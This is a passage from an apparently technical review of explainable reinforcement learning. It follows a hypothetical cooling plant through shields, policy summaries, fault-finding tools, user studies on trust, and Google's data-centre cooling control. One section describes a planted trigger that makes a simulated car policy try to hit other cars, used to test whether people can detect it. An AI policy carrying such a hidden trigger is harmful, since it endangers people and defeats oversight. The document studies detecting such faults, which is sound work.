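Proofs about a plant also depend on the model of the plant. Suppose engineers prove that the water in the invented plant stays below 9 °C at any load up to 1,500 kW, assuming that each chiller can remove 800 kW of heat. If scale in the tubes has reduced that capacity to 700 kW, a load of 1,450 kW will overheat the water. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the chillers is no longer true. The engineers could instead prove the result for any capacity between 650 and 800 kW. The guarantee would then hold despite the scale, but only up to a lower load.

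An engineer can check some properties without a model of the plant because they concern only the policy. Verma and colleagues proved that their acceleration program never changes its output by more than 0.49 in one step if the engine speed has been nearly constant. An engineer could similarly check every branch of a chiller tree to prove that it never starts the second machine below 500 kW. Bastani and colleagues also calculated how far the readings could be wrong before the tree's action changed. For example, if a tree starts the second chiller at 720 kW and the load is 740 kW, an error of up to 20 kW makes no difference. The calculation took less than three seconds per state for the Atari Pong tree. For a network, a specialised tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and failed to finish the fifth within an hour. That tool dates from 2017, so the difference in speed may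 be smaller now.

### Explaining the limits instead of the policy

Engineers can also leave the network opaque and make only its safety limits readable. A shield blocks any action that is too likely to break a safety rule and lets the policy choose among the rest. It is typically a huge table of states and permitted actions, so it is nearly as hard to understand as the network. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains the shield with three levels of trees.

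Suppose the chiller policy selects an action that would keep only one chiller running, and the shield blocks it. The first tree classifies the current state as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe. It might classify the state as critical, meaning that only some actions are acceptable, because one chiller is running and the load is above 780 kW. The second tree gives the permitted actions and the conditions that determine them. The third shows what could happen after the blocked action, even if the controller made the safest choice at every later step. It might show a 12% chance that the water exceeds 9 °C, when the owner allows at most 5%.

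In a simulated motorway with three lanes and variable speed, the shield had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, while the first-level tree had 57 and the second-level trees averaged 45. The first-level trees classify every state exactly as the shield does, so they avoid the problem of average fidelity. But people had to supply useful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest car, and the accuracy of the shield's risk figures depends on the accuracy of its model of the world. Rieder and colleagues measured the size of the trees but have not yet tested whether people understand them.

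An operator could learn from these explanations why the policy isn't allowed to stay on one chiller, but not why it starts a second at eleven in the morning when running either one or two would be safe. Decisions of the latter kind puzzle operators most.

### When readable forms grow too large

The main reply to Rudin is that a tree large enough to perform well may no longer be readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that someone can always trace the tests behind an action in VIPER's trees, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves. An engineer could follow one path through the 9,757-node half-cheetah tree after an incident but couldn't use the tree to predict how the robot would run. Keeping a policy small can also make it perform worse, as the slower racing car and the gear table's lost fuel savings show.

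Some of that size may come from the method instead of the task. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAGGER's, don't perform as well as trees of their size can. A large extracted tree is therefore weak evidence that no small one would work. Similarly, Rudin points out that comparisons on fixed data leave out the improvements people make once they can read a model. The engineer who corrects the odd gear in the table is making such an improvement.

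How much performance a readable policy gives up depends on the decision. If a network starts the second chiller at about 720 kW, as in Zhao and colleagues' simulation, a rule or a very small tree could probably replace that part of it with little loss of performance. Coordinating fifty readings with weather forecasts and changing electricity prices may need far more branches. Engineers can find out how large a tree they need by extracting trees of increasing size and running each one in the simulator. If a tree with fifteen nodes has a return of −47 and the network has −45, the owner can decide whether having a policy that the staff can read is worth a return that is lower by 2.

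## How can a policy's weak spots and the causes of its errors be found?

If switching to a readable tree would reduce performance too much, the owner will keep the network, and engineers will have to find its faults by studying how it behaves. They need different methods before deployment, when they have to check many situations quickly for possible failures, and after an incident, when they examine one event closely.

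### Choosing which moments to watch

Most of what engineers would see if they watched a policy run a simulated plant would be routine. A policy summary is a small set of situations chosen to show a person how a policy behaves. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) chooses them by state importance, the same gap between the best and worst Q-values that VIPER uses. The algorithm runs the policy in simulation, scores each state as it occurs, and keeps the highest-scoring moments. In the paper's experiments, it ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps each. Most of each clip comes before the important state, so viewers can see what led up to it.

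The most important moments are often similar. A chiller engineer would learn little more from five clips of the hottest afternoon of the year than from one. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that clip only if the new state is more important. This lets the summary keep situations that are less important but different.

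Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three policies that played Ms. Pac-Man, with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants saw clips of two policies and chose one to play on their behalf. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better policy were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips could be misleading, apparently because the best policy took more risks early. In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped with the hardest comparison, often because its summary showed a ghost catching the weaker player. Participants in that experiment chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers can't tell what a short summary leaves out.

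HIGHLIGHTS has the same problem as VIPER for finding weak spots, because it relies on the policy's own Q-values. Suppose the hypothetical chiller policy has never encountered a hot day with a failed cooling-tower fan. It estimates −50 for starting the second chiller and −51 for waiting, but the true value of waiting is −120. The state gets an importance of 1 instead of 70, so the summary will probably omit it. Amir and Amir acknowledge the problem and suggest combining the scores of several policies, which would help only if at least one of them had learned about the danger.

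*I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two policies of very different ability can also produce similar summaries if they act alike in the highest-scoring states. Sequeira and Gervasio argue for selecting moments by other criteria as well as the largest gap in Q-values. Saulières describes a summary method meant to show how a policy would behave in states that differ from those in training, which is closer to what an engineer needs before deployment.

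### Searching for a suspected fault

An engineer who already suspects a fault can search for it directly. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a program that finds clips matching a user's description. Using drop-down menus, the user chooses a starting situation, an ending situation and a condition on what happens in between. At the cooling plant, an engineer might search for clips that start with a load above 700 kW and end with the water above 9 °C, with only one chiller running throughout.

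The program translates the query into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events:

(start ∧ c) ∧ X(c U end)

Here c is the condition "only one chiller is running", X means "from the next step", and U means "until". The program reads the recordings forwards until it reaches the end of a matching stretch, then backwards to find where the stretch begins. The search takes about 0.2 seconds on average, which is less time than it takes to make the video.

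Wrong Q-values can't affect this search because it uses only recordings. But an expert has to define the menu terms, and the program can't show a situation that isn't in the recordings. If a query finds no clips of the water overheating during a fan failure, the policy may handle fan failures well, or the simulation may never have included one.

Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without training in logic could use the queries. On four of six multiple-choice questions, about 90% of participants answered correctly. They then planted a fault in a simulated car. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane with another car directly below it on the screen, and from then on it tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students looked for the trigger. Of the eight who used ASQ-IT, four eventually identified it exactly, compared with one of the five who watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV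 clips.

The groups are too small for that difference to mean much, but how participants' guesses changed is informative. After two example videos, four of the five people in the HIGHLIGHTS group had included the right trigger among their guesses, compared with two of the eight in the ASQ-IT group. Three of those four later dropped it for a vaguer answer. They couldn't request clips that would disprove a guess, and the clips they saw often showed the moments before a crash but not the event that caused it. Choosing clips by state importance may make this more likely, because the gap between Q-values is probably largest just before a crash, when the cause may already have passed. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for an overview, then using queries to examine particular behaviour.

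### Mapping the risk

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, offer a map of the whole policy that also shows where it runs risks. They train two separate value estimates for a finished policy, one for success at its task and one for safety:

Q_risk(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ]

where cₜ is the cost of breaking a safety limit t steps from now. This requires records of the policy's behaviour but no access to its network. The program then groups similar states into the nodes of a graph. One node at the cooling plant might be "one chiller on, high load", with arrows for the actions and the probabilities of where they lead. Each node also shows the average task value and risk of its actions, so the map combines a global explanation with local ones.

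Engineers can use the map to choose where to stress-test the policy. Shefin and colleagues took a policy that steers past obstacles to a goal and forced it to take harmful actions in the high-risk states. At an attack rate of 50%, its safety score fell by about 72%. But harmful actions would do damage in many states, so this doesn't prove the map had found the worst ones. The researchers then added a shield that switches control to a separate safety policy whenever the estimated risk passes a threshold. This made the system much safer without retraining the original policy.

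The study of whether people understood the explanations had 270 participants, 30 in each of nine conditions. The conditions combined three kinds of explanation with three methods of making the policy safer. Participants watched the policy succeed normally, fail under attack, and succeed under attack with a safety method in place. They then answered questions about what it would do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also chose the safer of two policies.

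| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected policy | Correct answers, protected policy | Chose the safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task value and risk in the riskiest states | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Graph without these values | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Graph with these values (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

The last column averages the three safety methods. Adding the values to the graph made no difference to answers about the unprotected policy, the one whose weak spots an engineer would most want to find. It raised the score for protected policies by 3.7 percentage points, but the main paper gives no significance test. Every condition included an explanation, and participants had already seen videos in which the unprotected policy failed, so the study doesn't show how many participants would have chosen the safer policy from the videos alone.

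The map also predicted the policies' actions poorly, so a person could read it correctly and still expect the wrong action. Its predictions were right 63% of the time for the undisturbed policy, 43% under attack, and about a third of the time for the protected policies. The error in its risk estimates ranged from 33% to 63% across five test cases, although Shefin and colleagues summarise it as less than 33.5%.

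### Finding the decisive steps

After a failure, an investigator has to find the decisions that determined the result. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposes learning this from many recorded episodes, by fitting a model that predicts an episode's final result from its sequence of states and actions. The model's last stage is a weighted sum over the time steps, and the weights show how much each step contributes to the prediction.

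A step can matter to the prediction without having affected the game, so Guo and colleagues check the answer by replaying the episode. They repeat the recorded actions up to the start of the supposedly decisive stretch, substitute random actions until it ends, and let the policy finish the game. Their score compares the length of the stretch with the change in the result:

score = log(l/T) − log(|d|/d_max)

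Here l is the length of the stretch, T the length of the episode, d the change in the final reward, and d_max the largest change possible in that game. Lower scores are better. If changing 5% of an episode shifts the final reward by half of d_max, the score is −2.3. If it takes 20% of the episode to do the same, the score is −0.9.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, build the random actions into the method. They train a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether to keep the policy's action or replace it with a random one. The mask has to replace a minimum share of the actions while keeping the total reward as close as possible to the original:

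minimise |η(π) − η(π̄)|

where η(π̄) is the policy's expected total reward and η(π) is its reward with the random actions included. The steps that the mask leaves alone are the critical ones. In Pong, for instance, the player can move at random while the ball is flying away, but not when it is about to arrive. Across ten games, the masked policies' rewards differed from the originals by 5.2% on average and 15% at most. StateMask also did better than EDGE on the replay test, and better than methods based on value estimates, which often give similar values to a whole run of consecutive states.

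Replacing a policy's actions with random ones can show that a result depended on a step, but not that the policy chose wrongly there. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE marked the last few steps as important, when the paddle missed the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the policy lost because its paddle was out of position, but earlier moves must have put it there. To explain a failure, an investigator needs to know what other action would have prevented it.

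Guo and colleagues looked for such actions by replaying each lost game ten times with random choices at five consecutive critical steps. They saved the choices that led to a win in a table for the policy to use if it met the same state again. This raised the share of games won by only 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points in three games, whereas random actions at critical steps had cut it by 65 points in Pong. Cheng and colleagues retrained policies from the start of the critical stretches and gained 0.5 to 2.4 points in four games. The gains were small partly because the policies were already well trained, and partly because it is much harder to find an action that wins a game than a step where a bad action loses it. *RICE* (2024) extends the retraining idea, using StateMask to improve policies whose training has stalled.

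In one experiment, Guo and colleagues used the decisive steps in a game to find a cause of a policy's losses. A simulated runner had to pass a blocker that fell to the ground in odd ways, which made the runner fall too. The blocker's movements coincided with the decisive steps in a game the runner lost, but mattered less in a game it won. The researchers guessed that observing the blocker disrupted the policy, so they hid the blocker from it at those steps. The runner's win rate then rose by 35 percentage points.

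These checks need a game or simulator that can return to an earlier state. Cheng and colleagues also warn that StateMask may miss important steps whose good and bad effects cancel out. An investigator at a plant may also have only one incident to study.

### A warm Saturday at the cooling plant

Suppose the water in the hypothetical plant reached 11 °C on a Saturday afternoon, 2 °C above the limit, because the policy didn't start the second chiller until 15:10. To reconstruct its decisions, the investigators need a log of readings, commands, alarms and overrides, as well as the inputs exactly as the network received them. Those inputs include any earlier readings in its memory and the load forecast as it stood at the time, since a forecast revised afterwards could make a reasonable decision look like a mistake. The investigators also need a record of what the machines actually did, and synchronised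 timestamps across all these records.

To identify the policy version, the investigators need the network's weights, the settings used to scale its inputs, the reward weights, and the logs it was trained on. If the policy is stochastic, the plant should record the probability the policy gave each action as well as the action it took. A plant that retrains its policy every month has to keep all of this for the old versions too.

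The investigators first give the stored inputs to the stored network. If its output doesn't match the record, either the inputs are incomplete or another version was running. Next, they start the simulator from the plant's state at noon and repeat the recorded actions. If the simulated water stays cool, the simulator is missing something that happened that day, and they can't yet rely on it. If the water reaches about 11 °C, they can try starting the second chiller at different times. Suppose starting it by 14:20 keeps the water below 9 °C, but starting it any later doesn't. The investigators then need to explain the decisions up to 14:20, even though the temperature chart looks most alarming an hour later.

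| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | Correct the reading in the stored inputs | The network now starts the chiller |
| Unfamiliar state | Look for similar states in the training logs, and compare the Q-value with simulated returns | Few similar states, and a poor estimate |
| Badly weighted reward | Split the simulated returns into energy, wear and overheating | Waiting has the best total, but the owner rejects the trade-off |
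| Correct action, bad luck | Simulate many afternoons using only what was known at 14:20 | Waiting usually ends well, and the owner accepts the remaining risk |

Say the recorded load was 610 kW and hadn't changed for fifty minutes. The investigators can calculate the load independently from the water flow and the difference between the return and supply temperatures. With 40 kg of water per second and a difference of 5 °C, the load is 4.19 × 40 × 5 = 838 kW, more than one chiller can remove. If they replace 610 kW with 838 kW in the stored inputs and the probability of starting the second chiller rises from 0.05 to 0.97, the frozen sensor explains the policy's choice.

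If the sensors were right, the state may have been unusual. Perhaps a conference had filled the building, and the logs contain no Saturday with a load above 500 kW. The network's Q-value for waiting is −50, but the average simulated return is −80. If changing only the day to Tuesday makes the network start the chiller, it has probably learned to associate weekends with low loads.

A bad reward and bad luck are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the policy may have made the best choice under the reward it was given. In the earlier example, running the second chiller added a penalty of 15 for electricity and wear but avoided an overheating penalty of 25. Waiting has the higher expected return whenever the chance of overheating is below 15/25, or 60%. If the water overheats in 300 of 1,000 simulated afternoons, the expected penalty for waiting is 7.5, so the policy was right to wait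 under its reward. An owner who accepts at most a 5% chance of overheating would still say that the reward was wrong, or that the policy needed a firm limit. If the water overheats in only 20 of the 1,000 afternoons, all because the running chiller breaks down without warning, it is reasonable to attribute the overheating to bad luck.

An error may also have more than one cause. If the sensor froze on the day of the conference, the investigators should correct the load reading and the policy's response to busy Saturdays separately in the simulator, then both together. If the water stays below 9 °C only with both corrections, replacing the sensor alone won't prevent another overheating. Engineers can then add that Saturday's readings, with and without the frozen sensor, to the tests that every new version must pass before it controls the plant.

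## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

The people investigating the warm Saturday can check their explanation by correcting the sensor reading and running the simulator again. An operator who reads an explanation during a shift can't do this, so researchers have to test with people whether the explanation helps. But only 55 of the 238 papers on explainable RL that Saulières counted included a user study. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite an earlier survey that found almost the same share, 16 of 74.

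### What the studies measure

Researchers can ask people what they think of an explanation, or set them a task and see how well they do it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings aren't enough, because they measure users' opinions but not whether the explanation works. The table lists four tasks they propose and three that other studies use (finding a fault, choosing between policies, and deciding when to overrule).

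| Task | Example at the cooling plant | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will it start the second chiller now? | Often easy to guess, and reveals little about plans that take hours |
| Identify the goal | Is it saving electricity or sparing the compressors? | Researchers must train several policies with different rewards |
| Identify the next sub-goal | Is it pre-cooling the building? | Nobody has an agreed definition of a sub-goal |
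| Say what would change the action | At what load would it stay on one chiller? | Some explanations already contain the answer |
| Find a fault | Why did the water overheat? | Researchers must know the true cause |
| Choose the better policy | Which of two controllers should we install? | People can choose correctly without knowing why |
| Overrule only bad actions | Should I stop this early start? | Someone must establish which actions were right |

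An explanation that helps people with one task may not help them with another. An operator who knows that the policy starts the second chiller at 720 kW can predict every start, but may not realise that 720 kW is too late when the first chiller's tubes are scaled.

### Predicting what a policy will do

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched a policy play a simple strategy game in which a tank had to attack one of four areas at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the game. The other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars (which split each Q-value into six types of reward), or both. Participants predicted each attack before seeing its explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions.

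No group's predictions improved over the session. At three decision points, people with both kinds of explanation did worst and people with neither did best. Some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen, when a simple rule such as "attack the weakest enemy" would have given the right answer. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. When the policy did something counterintuitive, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group beat the 25% expected from guessing.

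The explanations did help people describe the policy. At the end, participants wrote how they thought it made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. The group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group with neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012), and saliency maps had a weaker effect that could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The people who gave the best descriptions were sometimes the worst at predicting the next move.

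Towers and colleagues asked about goals instead of single moves. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man policies, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They showed 100 online participants situations from the game, each with an explanation, and asked which of the four goals the policy was pursuing.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating for ease, out of 5 |
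|---|---|---|
| Video of what the policy did in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants did best with the two explanations that describe the future, as one would expect if the reasons for an action lie mostly in its later consequences. But with the reward forecast, they did clearly better than guessing only for the policy that tried to lose a life, which they could recognise because its rewards were negative. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

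Nobody in this study saw the situations without an explanation, so the scores show how the four methods compare but not how much each one helps. Several participants also found the task or the explanations confusing, so clearer instructions might have raised the scores.

### Noticing mistakes

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2019) cited *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) as an example of how to evaluate explanations, though it isn't about RL. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited on Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. In the first three, the formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment, and participants saw either the formula itself or only its result. The formula's predictions were the same in every group for nearly all the apartments, so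 any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented it.

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, but on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the results of the eight-input formula. On average, participants would have done better to accept the predictions unchanged.

The researchers also included apartments that the formula priced badly. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing any predictions, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people who also saw a warning that the apartment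 was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

The visible formula did help the researchers, who used it to work out which apartments would produce a bad prediction. Like them, an engineer testing a policy before deployment has time to study its rules. An operator who has to judge one action after another is more like the participants, and might gain more from a warning such as "this load is higher than any in the training logs" than from seeing the rules. An experiment on apartment prices can't establish whether such warnings would help in a control room, but that would be easy to test.

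The clearest success comes from Singh and colleagues' study of a simulated coffee-making robot. They randomly assigned 70 online participants to two groups. Both groups watched the robot fail and saw four snapshots of the attempt, and one group, of 37 people, also saw generated pictures of the situation the policy would have needed in order to act correctly. Participants identified the cause of the failure by choosing an object and what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

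| What had changed | Correct with the pictures (37 people) | Correct without them (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
| An unneeded object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| A needed object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked a needed object | 62% | 27% |
| A needed object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| All four cases | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant in each case, and the pictures didn't slow people down, as both groups took a little over three and a half minutes per case. However, the method suited the task unusually well, because every failure came from a changed object and participants could often find the cause by comparing two pictures. Comparing pictures this way wouldn't reveal a badly weighted reward at a cooling plant.

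Reward bars can expose a different kind of fault. The tank policy in the strategy game overestimated the penalties for hitting its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned these estimates while exploring, when it sometimes attacked friends at random. The finished policy didn't attack friends, so people couldn't see the fault by watching it play. Only participants who had seen the reward bars mentioned it. They were eight of the about sixty who had seen the bars, though nobody had asked them to look for faults.

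### Trust in a policy that is wrong

Papers on explainable RL often aim to increase users' trust. Mehmeti and colleagues present their charts for air traffic control as a way to do this, and *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) describes explanations meant to help a user "gain trust and rely on" the policy. But an explanation does harm if it makes an operator trust a bad action.

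Suppose the hypothetical chiller policy takes 100 surprising actions, of which 80 are sound and 20 are harmful. Overruling a sound action causes a loss of 1 unit, and allowing a harmful one causes a loss of 10. Without explanations, the operator allows 70% of both kinds. With persuasive explanations, the operator allows 95% of both, and with informative ones, 90% of the sound actions but only 30% of the harmful ones.

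| Explanation | Sound actions allowed | Harmful actions allowed | Correct decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 62 | 164 |
| Persuasive | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 77 | 194 |
| Informative | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 86 | 68 |

The persuasive explanation doesn't indicate which actions are harmful, yet it raises correct decisions from 62 to 77 because most of the actions are sound. It also makes the outcome more expensive. A study therefore has to include harmful actions and report the results for them separately.

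Singh and colleagues hypothesized that the pictures would help people find causes, make them more satisfied, increase their trust, and reduce their mental effort. The results supported all four hypotheses, but the trust result (p ≈ 0.034) is hard to interpret. Participants had just watched the robot fail all four times, so they had no good reason to trust it more. However, one of the trust statements was "I am wary of the tool", so some people may have been rating the failure reports instead, which they could reasonably have trusted more.

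People's confidence in their answers can be just as misleading. When participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study saw a sentence stating the next action, they were confident or very confident in 220 of 400 answers, but only about 28% of those answers were right. Of the 48 very confident answers, 21% were right. For the videos, accuracy generally rose with confidence, from 31% for "unconfident" to 60% for "very confident". Participants' ratings of how easy the explanations were to use and how well they understood them didn't correlate with their accuracy.

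What people say about trust can also differ from what they do. In the first apartment experiment, participants reported more confidence in the visible two-input formula than in the hidden eight-input one, but followed both equally closely. The third experiment measured the change in their estimates directly, as the weight of advice:

W = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, m the formula's prediction, and u₂ the final estimate. If an operator plans to start the second chiller at one o'clock, the policy recommends eleven, and the operator settles on noon, the weight is 0.5. In the experiment, the weight didn't differ significantly between the two formulas, or between a hidden formula and the same predictions labelled as a human expert's. A high weight is desirable only when the advice is good, so this measure also has to be reported separately for good and bad advice.

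### Measures that need no participants

Testing every version of an explanation on people would be slow and expensive, so researchers also use automatic measures. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), Terra, Ahmed and colleagues describe a set of these measures, which they developed at the telecommunications company Ericsson. In their industrial example, a policy tilts the antennas of seven simulated base stations to improve the phone signal. A typical explanation lists conditions under which the policy tilts an antenna upwards, such as low throughput combined with below-medium interference.

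Their program converts these explanations into rules. It counts all the conditions, those that appear under more than one action, and the recorded states that no condition covers. Then it measures how often the rules give the same action as the policy, and finally it uses the rules to control the antennas.

| Controller | Average number of conditions | Agreement with the policy | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
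| Rules with two levels (low and high) | 16.8 | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| Rules with six levels | 20.0 | 80.2% | 10.10 |
| Original network | – | – | 11.08 |

The six-level rules matched the network more often but earned less reward. The gap is small and could be partly due to chance, but Terra and colleagues attribute the rules' poor results on two other tasks to a few mistakes in critical states.

Neither test can detect a misunderstanding. The program chooses the thresholds for words such as "high" to separate the policy's actions as well as possible. Terra and colleagues give the example of an expert who calls a signal-to-interference ratio high when it is above 13 dB, while a threshold of 10 dB might separate the actions better. Moving the threshold could make the rules more faithful to the policy, but the expert would then misread "high". Counting conditions also doesn't show whether anyone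 can remember twenty of them.

Saulières describes another automatic test, in which a program plays Connect Four but sees only the squares that an explanation marks as important. If it still wins, those squares contain enough information to play well, but a person looking at them might not understand why they matter.

Automatic measures are most useful for rejecting bad explanations before anyone tests them on people. User studies can't replace these measures, because people can find an explanation helpful even when it misrepresents how the policy works, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted words.

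### From volunteers to working operators

Saulières cites a scheme that divides evaluations into those with experts doing their real task, those with lay people, and those with no participants. The user studies above used lay people, mostly online volunteers or people recruited at a university. The safety study by Shefin and colleagues, for example, combined students with online recruits.

Operators differ from these volunteers in ways that could change the results in either direction. They know the plant, so they might notice an odd reading that a volunteer would miss, much as a property dealer would notice a home with one bedroom and three bathrooms. They also have alarms to answer and less time to read. Someone who has worked with a controller for two years has seen it succeed and fail hundreds of times, while the volunteers had between a few minutes and two hours.

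There is much less evidence from working operators. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), air traffic controllers thought aloud as they watched two programs, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated aircraft. Neither program had learned by RL. Hawk follows rules, and Falcon optimises the plans of all the aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that affected the decision, and for Falcon it also showed the planned routes.

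The controllers used the display to find faults. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the controllers considered the 12-knot difference in speed negligible and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In another case, they couldn't see why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. They found Falcon's complete plans useful but harder to interpret.

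The controllers' trust depended on whether a program controlled traffic the way a competent colleague would. One controller described becoming steadily more negative as a program repeated the same failure. Procter and colleagues conclude that people may distrust a program whose behaviour is transparent and safe if it falls short of professional standards. These controllers had good reasons for their doubts, yet the usual questionnaires would count an explanation that lowered trust as a failure.

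These findings are preliminary and come from sessions meant to improve the display. They show how controllers used the information, but without a comparison group they can't show how much it improved the controllers' judgement. The EXPLAIN Project also worked with operators, but on forecasts and alarms instead of learned controllers. Neither project tested whether an explanation helps an operator decide when to overrule an RL policy.

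Researchers could test this in a plant's training simulator. They would show operators both sound and harmful actions, with or without an explanation, and record which actions the operators stopped. If operators stop 50% of harmful actions without an explanation, the researchers would need about 93 judgements of harmful actions in each condition to detect a rise to 70%, by the usual standards of 80% power and a 5% significance level. With twelve operators, that is roughly 16 harmful actions each across the two conditions. In practice they would need more, because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

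The same experiment could address the other needs Saulières lists, which are comparing methods, using more varied measures, and building proper interfaces. Some operators could see reward bars and others a simulated forecast, all on the control room's normal display. A single plant might not have enough staff for so many groups, but a company that runs the same controller in fifty buildings could combine their results.

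## What have operators relied on where reinforcement learning runs real equipment?

Experiments of that kind are still missing, but a few operators already work alongside a learned policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds that field applications of RL outside games, robots and language models are rare and seldom well documented. Those it examines generally give the policy only a few things to control, prevent costly exploration, and have a strong existing method to compare it with.

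### From advice to control in Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out themselves. They learned some useful practices this way, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but following the advice took too much effort and supervision. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), the operators then asked whether the system could save as much energy without the manual work.

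By August 2018, the system controlled the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. Of the combinations that met the safety constraints, the system chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

Google built in eight safety mechanisms. One discarded any action in which the system had low confidence. Another checked each action twice, first against limits the operators had defined and then, at the data centre, against the local control system's own limits. Operators could also switch from AI control back to the conventional rules, the fallback controller, at any time. Google also kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. The second check guards against faulty software in the cloud, but both checks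 can pass the same bad command if they use the same frozen sensor.

The savings, measured against the period before AI control, grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months, which Gasparik and colleagues attribute to more data. This comparison can't rule out the effects of changes in weather or equipment, and one of the system's successful strategies was to make unusually cold water in winter. The 40% saving reported from the 2016 recommendations is also uncertain. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) mentions criticism that the figure had not been peer reviewed and was not reproducible.

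The 2018 announcement doesn't use the term "reinforcement learning", although the later trials in commercial buildings used an RL algorithm with a similar core. A separate Google project, described in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018), did use the term. Its controller learned to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor after a few hours of exploration. It relied on a learned model of the floor, whose forecasts engineers can inspect.

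### Two commercial cooling plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account. It describes live trials at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building management systems, and included Mankowitz, one of the three researchers who first listed the nine obstacles.

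The controller, which had no policy network, used 50 of the 176 available measurements to choose 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flow, and the number of cooling towers in use. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 constraints on the settings themselves. Ten neural networks then predicted 25 numbers for each combination: the plant's energy use, and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained readings would reach.

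The ten networks started from different random weights, and they tend to disagree most where data is scarce. The controller therefore used the spread of their predictions, σ, as a safety margin. For a reading with an upper limit u, it kept a combination a only if

μ_c(a) + σ_c(a) ≤ u

where μ_c is the average prediction for that reading. From the combinations that remained, it normally chose the one with the lowest μ_E(a) + σ_E(a), the predicted energy use plus its spread. With invented numbers and a limit of 9 °C on the water temperature, the choice might look like this:

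| Settings | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted peak temperature (°C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 ± 5 | 8.8 ± 0.4 | Rejected, because 8.8 + 0.4 exceeds 9 |
| B | 220 ± 25 | 8.2 ± 0.3 | Allowed, with a power score of 245 |
| C | 230 ± 5 | 8.0 ± 0.2 | Allowed and chosen, with a power score of 235 |

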